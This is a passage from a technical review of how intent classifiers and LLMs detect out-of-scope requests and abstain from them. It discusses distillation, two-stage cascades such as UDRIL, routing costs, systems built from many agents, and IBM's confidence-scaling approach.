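A student model can also inherit its teacher's faults. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), an LLM answered multiple-choice questions with 74.5% average confidence but only 44.7% accuracy. A small student trained on its output probabilities had 48% average confidence and 26.6% accuracy. Another student, trained on the outputs of a probe of the teacher's internal vectors, had 35.5% average confidence and 29.4% accuracy. The second student was better calibrated overall, but these averages don't show whether it was more confident when it was right. If it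 had given every answer 29.4% confidence, its average confidence would have matched its accuracy, but the scores would have been no help in deciding when to abstain.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that confident students matched their teacher's confidence, but less confident students underestimated it, and by more when the teacher was larger. A student that uses a large teacher's confidence threshold could therefore abstain too often.

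There is less direct evidence on abstention in distilled LLMs. One of the reasoning models on AbstentionBench was a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but Kirichenko and colleagues compared it with the original Llama, not with R1. The distilled model had lower recall, which shows that the extra training reduced Llama's recall but not whether the student abstains less reliably than its teacher. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes the transfer of calibration to smaller student agents as largely untested.

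### Three differences between small and large models

The small and large models in a comparison usually differ in more than their number of parameters. The large model has often learned from a broader range of text, and its developers may have trained it to refuse. RoBERTa and Claude Haiku, compared earlier on CLINC150, differ in all these ways.

Comparisons within one model family come closest to isolating the effect of parameter count. Size made almost no difference to Llama's average recall on AbstentionBench, and BERT Large was only slightly better than BERT Base at detecting unfamiliar text. In the ELOQ test, the effect of size depended on the prompt. The largest Qwen-3 models were generally better than the smallest at refusing off-topic questions, but refusal didn't improve with every increase in size. More parameters can therefore help, but not reliably without suitable instructions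 or training.

When a test reports only wrong answers, a model trained on broader data can look better at recognising its limits simply because it knows more. Suppose a small model can answer 60 of 100 questions and a large one can answer 90. If each abstains on half of the questions it can't answer, the small model gives 20 wrong answers and the large one gives five, although both have an abstention recall of 50%.

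Comparing RoBERTa Large with BERT Large gives a rough idea of the effect of broader data, since RoBERTa's larger pretraining dataset is one of the main differences between them. After training on short film reviews, RoBERTa classified 92.8% of longer ones correctly, and BERT 88.3%. However, RoBERTa's average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar texts was almost the same as BERT's, and its false-refusal rate at 95% recall was higher. Broader data seems to have helped more with classifying unfamiliar but valid inputs than with rejecting invalid ones.

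Abstention can change a lot during training even when model size stays fixed. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, supervised and preference training raised abstention recall for most kinds of unanswerable question. But supervised training sharply lowered it for questions with missing context, perhaps because the training data contained few of them. Some of the gains may come from familiarity with the benchmark, since the training data included examples from one of its source datasets.

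Kirichenko and colleagues report consistent results for the 70-billion-parameter version, which suggests that the effects of training aren't limited to one model size. But each training stage changed much more than refusals. To measure how much refusal training contributes, researchers would need to train small and large models from one family with and without the same refusal examples, then test them on answerable and unanswerable questions.

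## Combining a fast classifier with a larger model or a person

A two-stage system runs a small, fast classifier on every request. It calls an LLM, which can answer "none of these", only when the classifier's answer looks doubtful.

Zaera and colleagues built such a system, called UDRIL, around the classifier of an assistant that handles tens of thousands of user interactions a day. Suppose a customer asks a mattress shop's assistant to collect an old sofa, a service the shop doesn't offer. UDRIL would process the request as follows:

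1. DistilBERT, trained only on supported intents, gives every intent a probability. The top three are returns, delivery and cancellation.
2. NNK-Means measures how badly its cluster centres rebuild the request's vector. The error is 0.12.
3. The system compares the error with a threshold. At a threshold of 0.15, it would treat the request as a return. At 0.10, it sends the request to the LLM, Llama 3.1 8B.
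4. Llama reads descriptions of the three candidate intents and chooses one of them or "out of scope".

Only Llama can refuse a request in this system. It can't pick an intent that DistilBERT ranked fourth, so when that intent is the correct one, the best Llama can do is refuse the request.

Zaera and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse unsupported requests without collecting any examples of them. They turned each supported request into two training examples. One lists the classifier's top three intents, with the correct intent as the answer. The other lists three random intents that exclude the correct one, with "out of scope" as the answer. Five requests per intent were enough. However, random intents will seldom resemble the request, whereas in use Llama is given the classifier's top three. Taking the wrong intents from the classifier's ranking would make the training examples harder.

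The table shows F1 averaged over the three HINT3 chatbots and F1 on the company's own data, which has 6,492 real messages and 42 intents.

| Requests sent to Llama | HINT3, not fine-tuned | HINT3, fine-tuned | Company, not fine-tuned | Company, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few (threshold 0.15) | 0.607 | 0.722 | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| More (0.10) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.826 | 0.857 |
| Most (0.05) | 0.628 | 0.761 | 0.790 | 0.853 |
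| All | 0.623 | 0.757 | 0.748 | 0.850 |

Fine-tuning made more difference than the threshold. Sending more of the company's messages to Llama steadily lowered F1 without fine-tuning but hardly changed it with fine-tuning. On HINT3, sending every request to the fine-tuned model was no better than sending most of them.

When all company messages went to Llama, fine-tuning raised OOS recall from 0.403 to 0.698 and accuracy on supported messages from 76.8% to 85.6%. Precision stayed at about 0.51, so roughly half of the refused messages were supported. On HINT3, the gain in recall came with lower accuracy on supported requests, which fell from 80.6% to 74.3% for the mattress shop and from 59.9% to 54.7% for the gaming company.

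### Routing by disagreement

Arora and colleagues built a similar hybrid in 2024. Its first stage is SetFit with negative augmentation, which they run up to 20 times with dropout on. They call a prediction uncertain if the number of different labels is "greater than 1 or less than M/2", where M is the number of runs. Every request meets that condition, so they presumably mean "and". In that case, a request that gets two different labels in five runs would go to the LLM but one that gets three would not, so the LLM would never receive the requests on which the small model is least consistent.

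The results below are for 20 runs, with Claude 3 Haiku as the LLM. In the OADP dataset, the training questions came from a shopping assistant and the test questions from a forum.

| | Small model | Hybrid | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, five datasets with matching training and test data | 0.698 | 0.740 | 0.760 |
| F1, OADP | 0.459 | 0.485 | 0.619 |
| F1, all six | 0.658 | 0.697 | 0.736 |
| Average latency | 0.03 s | 1.29 s | 2.35 s |

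The hybrid came within two points of the LLM on matching data and within four points overall, at 55% of the LLM's latency. With Mistral Large as the LLM, the gaps were 2.0 and 3.4 points, and the hybrid's latency was 43% of Mistral Large's. On the gaming chatbot, the hybrid scored 0.690, compared with 0.639 for the small model alone and 0.646 for Claude alone.

The hybrid did much worse on OADP than its average suggests. It closed about two thirds of the gap between the small model and the LLM on matching data, but only a sixth on OADP, where improvement was most needed. Unfamiliar questions lowered the small model's accuracy, but its runs didn't disagree often enough to send those questions to the LLM.

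Castillo-López and colleagues used the same idea in their hospital test, but measured disagreement among five BERT classifiers trained from different random starting points. The published latencies were 0.065 seconds for BERT, 1.925 for the LLM, Mixtral, and 1.100 for the combination, so (1.100 − 0.065) / 1.925, or 54%, of the utterances went on to Mixtral. That is 86 of the 160 utterances, the same number that BERT refused when used alone.

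In the second stage, the LLM distilled from DeepSeek-R1, given the shortened list of intents, refused only nine of the 23 unsupported utterances that BERT had caught, according to counts recovered from the percentages. That was still two more than the LLM caught alone, and the combination also answered three more supported utterances correctly. On the television dialogues, routing to the same LLM gave an out-of-scope F1 of 29.5%, lower than either BERT or the LLM achieved alone, but the combination labelled 41.7% of supported utterances correctly, about four times BERT's share.

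### When the first stage is confidently wrong

If the classifier gives an unsupported request a familiar-looking vector, the system answers without consulting the LLM. In a system like UDRIL, where only the LLM can refuse,

OOS recall = share of unsupported requests sent to the LLM × share of those it refuses

On HINT3's data from a supplement seller, UDRIL sent between 70% and 96% of unsupported requests to Llama, depending on the threshold. When it sent 70%, even a perfect LLM could have caught no more than that. When it sent 96%, recall was 74.4%, so Llama refused about 78% of the unsupported requests it received. Most of the misses at that threshold were requests that Llama received but didn't refuse, so a better router could have raised recall by only a few points.

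The best routing rule depends on both models. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that a system should consult the second model when

P(second model is right) − P(first model is right) > c

where c is the cost of the second call, measured in the same units as an error. Suppose c is 0.10. If the first model has a 50% chance of being right on a request and the second has 55%, the call isn't worth making. If the chances are 70% and 95%, it is. A rule based only on the first model's confidence would send the first request before the second.

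The first model's confidence alone is enough to decide when to pass a request to a second model if the second model is equally reliable on every request. Jitkrittum and colleagues note that relying on confidence can fail when the second model is a specialist, the labels are noisy, or the data have changed since training. A second opinion is very useful for unsupported requests, but the first model's confidence may not reflect this.

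*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* gives a formula that separates these effects. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) relates a cascade's error rate to what random routing would achieve. If r is the share of requests sent on, e₁ and e₂ are the two models' error rates, and D is 1 for requests sent on and 0 for the rest, the relationship can be written as

error = (1 − r)e₁ + r e₂ + Cov(D, second model wrong) − Cov(D, first model wrong)

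Suppose the first model gets 15 of 100 requests wrong, the second gets eight wrong, and the cascade passes 20 requests from the first to the second. If it chose those 20 at random, it would make 13.6 errors on average. If the 20 include ten that the first model gets wrong and five that the second gets wrong, the cascade makes 5 + 5 = 10 errors. Routing helps when it passes on the requests the first model gets wrong, but those are often hard for the second model too. In the paper's experiments, Llama 3.1 405B worked especially well as the first model despite poor results on its own, because it was good at checking its own answers.

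Sending on more requests doesn't always help, either. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a setup with the strongest model first. Accuracy on three types of hallucination peaked when that model sent on 20–30% of items. On another type, sending on items lowered accuracy at every rate tested.

Changes in the input can also make the first stage escalate less often. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026, *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*) gradually degraded the images given to a two-model cascade. On a ten-class task, accuracy fell from 92.2% to 80–85%, but the share of images sent to the larger model also fell, from 50.5% to 34–39%. An operator watching only the routing rate would have thought the inputs had become easier. OADP shows a text router failing in a similar way, although unfamiliar wording is a different problem from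 image blur. Xu and colleagues also criticise UDRIL's routing as unstable when the data drift, although they wrongly describe its score as dropout.

An operator can find high-confidence errors by sending a small random sample of high-confidence cases to the LLM or a person. Urgent requests need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the router's confidence. *KumbhDoot* (2026) describes a public-service assistant for mass gatherings that checks each message for emergency phrases before choosing an intent and handles any match with fixed rules. A bank could treat reports of stolen cards the same way.

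### What the second stage costs

If every request goes through the first stage and a share r goes on to the second, the expected cost per request is

expected cost = first-stage cost + r × second-stage cost

The share r depends on the traffic. Suppose a router forwards 90% of unsupported requests and 12% of supported ones, and the classifier costs $0.02 per 1,000 requests. The LLM costs $0.25 per 1,000, the price Rodrigues and Vas give for Claude Haiku. The table also uses their median response times, 2.4 milliseconds for the classifier and 981 for the LLM, as rough averages.

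| Requests out of scope | Sent to the LLM | Cost per 1,000 requests | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.8% | $0.052 | 128 ms |
| 10% | 19.8% | $0.070 | 197 ms |
| 50% | 51.0% | $0.148 | 503 ms |

Most customers wait 2.4 milliseconds and the rest wait almost a second, for an average of 197 milliseconds. A spoken assistant would therefore need a way to fill the longer pause, even if its average wait seemed acceptable.

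At these prices, the two-stage system is cheaper than the LLM alone as long as r stays below 1 − 0.02/0.25, or 92%. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) reports a benchmark that exceeded such a limit. The first model was so uncertain that it sent every question to the second, so every question incurred the cost of both models. The cascade also answered only 45.7% of questions correctly, compared with 51.0% for the second model alone, because it restricted which answers the second model could give. UDRIL's list of three candidates is a similar restriction, so a team should also test its LLM with the full list.

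The system also needs a rule for when the LLM call fails or returns an unreadable reply. The hybrid in *Large Language Models, Encoder Architectures and Hybrid Approaches for Patent Classification* (2026) keeps the small model's label if it can't parse the LLM's reply. That makes sense for patents, which must receive a category. With a customer request, the system would be acting on a label it had already flagged as uncertain, so asking the customer to try again is safer.

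### Systems of many specialised models

Some assistants consist of many specialised components, for example one for payments, one for travel and one for reminders. If each component decides for itself whether to accept a request, small error rates add up. Suppose 20 components each wrongly accept 5% of foreign requests, meaning those outside their own scope, and their errors are independent. For a request that none of them supports, the chance that at least one accepts is

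1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If errors were independent, keeping the chance that at least one of 20 components wrongly accepts a foreign request to 5% would require each component to wrongly accept only about 0.26% of them. A threshold that strict would probably make each component refuse many of its own requests. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since an ambiguous request may cause errors in several components at once. If each component wrongly accepts 5% of foreign requests, the combined chance ranges from 5%, when all 20 always make the same mistakes, to 100%, when their mistakes never coincide.

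A central router makes one decision instead of 20, but it needs information about what every component can do. *One Agent To Rule Them All* (Clarke, Peper and colleagues, 2022) compared such a router with a system that sends each question to every assistant and then chooses among the replies. The comparison used commercial assistants, including Alexa and Google Assistant.

| Method | Accuracy, 4 assistants | Accuracy, 19 assistants |
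|---|---|---|
| Best single assistant | 51.8% | 48.1% |
| Router trained on example questions | 69.0% | 61.9% |
| Choosing among all replies | 79.7% | 83.6% |

The router got worse as assistants were added, partly because several covered the same subjects. Knowing that two assistants handle weather isn't enough to tell which one can answer a question about humidity. Choosing among the assistants' replies avoids this problem because the system can check which ones answer the question. In one example, Ford's car assistant replied "Out of scope!" to a weather question, while Alexa read out an irrelevant web result. This method requires 19 calls per question and a wait for the slowest assistant.

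These figures leave out the questions that matter most for scope. Clarke and colleagues measured accuracy only on the 1,186 test questions that had at least one reply most of the human judges considered right. The other 664 (36%) had none. Even with the best method, a system that always picks a reply would be right on at most about 54% of the full set, so it needs to be able to reject every reply. If a final check rejected nine in ten wrong acceptances in the 20-component example, the chance of at least one getting through would fall from 64% to about 10%, again assuming independence.

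Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, tested components that offer to handle a request instead of being chosen by a controller. A main agent posts the request on a shared board, and each helper decides whether its own files are relevant. The main agent can ignore any reply. The system solved 13% to 57% more data problems, in relative terms, than the best alternative. A controller is at a disadvantage here because it can't know what every file contains, whereas a bank usually knows what its components do. The benchmarks didn't measure whether the system turned down impossible problems.

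One compromise is a hierarchy, as in *VISAGENT* (2026), a voice system that first decides whether a request needs an outside service and, if so, in which subject area. An LLM then chooses among the services registered in that area. If a first step like this passed a request to only five of the 20 components, the chance of a wrong acceptance would fall from 64% to 23%. But a request sent to the wrong area would never reach the right component.

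The router also needs an option to select no agent. The router in *Scriptorium* (2026), a library search platform, can only delegate a request or ask for clarification. When its confidence is below 0.7, it lists all the active agents and asks the user to choose. This works well for an ambiguous request, but a user whose request fits none of the agents gets a list of wrong options.

### Asking again or handing over

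The banking design in *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (2026) asks the customer to rephrase, or rewrites the query for them, when the classifier's confidence is below 0.85. Rewording helps only if the assistant supports the request. Asking for clarification once, then clearly refusing or transferring the customer to a person, would keep customers from having to rephrase repeatedly.

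IBM's assistant platform, described in *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023), shows what such decisions involve at scale. More than 10,000 customers use it to build chatbots, and all the language-understanding steps together must finish within 10 milliseconds. That leaves no time for an LLM call like Claude's. The platform instead reduces the classifier's confidence according to the request's distance d from the nearest training example:

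final confidence = (1 − f(d)) × classifier confidence

For distances of 0.5 or more, f(d) equals d. Below that, f(d) follows an S-shaped curve meant to keep the reduction in confidence small. With the default threshold of 0.2, a label with a confidence of 0.9 is kept at a distance of 0.6, where its final confidence is 0.36, but dropped at 0.8, where it is 0.18.

This raised average OOS recall across the benchmark datasets from 65.2% with confidence alone to 79.3%, with almost no change in accuracy on supported requests. On HINT3, recall rose from 43.7% to 54.9%, but accuracy on supported requests fell from 75.1% to 69.4%. An extra label for unsupported requests caught 92.8% of near requests of the kinds in its training data, compared with 80.8% for IBM's method. It caught only 32.7% of far requests, compared with 71.4% for IBM's method.

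IBM's customers judge a chatbot by *containment*, the share of conversations that it doesn't pass to a person for quality reasons. Containment is a risky target on its own because a bot that confidently gives wrong answers may contain more conversations than one that detects requests it can't handle, at least until users demand a person.

Chatbot designers also use confidence scores to decide when to transfer a conversation, so a new detector can disrupt these rules even if it is more accurate. IBM therefore ran its detector on a random 10% of live traffic for months before customers saw its results. For more than 85% of queries, the top confidence score changed by less than 10%. This is evidence of a smooth transition, but it doesn't show that decisions improved. The paper also doesn't report what share of conversations chatbots using the new detector handled without a transfer.

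Staff time usually costs far more than computation. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests a day, 10% of them unsupported, and hands staff 80% of the unsupported requests and 5% of the supported ones. Staff then receive 800 + 450 = 1,250 requests. At four minutes each, that is about 83 hours of work a day. If the unsupported share doubles, the work rises to 133 hours. At Claude Haiku's price, an LLM could check the original 1,250 requests first for about 31 cents. It could return some of the 450 supported requests to the right intent and politely decline unrelated questions, such as those about football, leaving staff with requests that the business might want to meet.

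### Using refusals to extend the scope

Zaera and colleagues suggest using detected out-of-scope requests to extend what the assistant covers, after separating wrongly refused requests from unsupported ones. The wrongly refused requests, about half of the refusals on their company's data, belong in the training data for existing intents, and only the rest are evidence of demand for something new.

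The log is also a biased measure of that demand, because it contains only the unsupported requests that the system caught. The system is most likely to miss requests close to an existing intent, and these may be for the services that are easiest to add. This is another reason to sample accepted requests.

Zaera and colleagues say that their fine-tuned LLM needs no extra work when the list of intents changes. The claim has support, since a model fine-tuned on the supplement seller's intent descriptions did about as well on the other two HINT3 chatbots as models fine-tuned on those chatbots' own descriptions. But the LLM receives only the candidates that DistilBERT proposes, and DistilBERT can't propose a new intent until someone retrains it. Until then, the system can at best refuse requests with the new intent.

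An assistant with a broader scope can have fewer requests to refuse. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes a digital presenter for live shopping streams, whose designers included casual chat in its scope. Chat and engagement make up about 19% of its traffic and follow-up clarifications about 16%, and it silently refuses less than 1% as irrelevant. In HINT3's three chatbots, 42% to 72% of messages were out of scope. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the presenter's figure covers only what the system refused and would miss any unsupported message that it answered. Silence may suit a busy stream, where viewers don't expect a reply to every comment, but it would leave a bank's customer not knowing whether to ask again.
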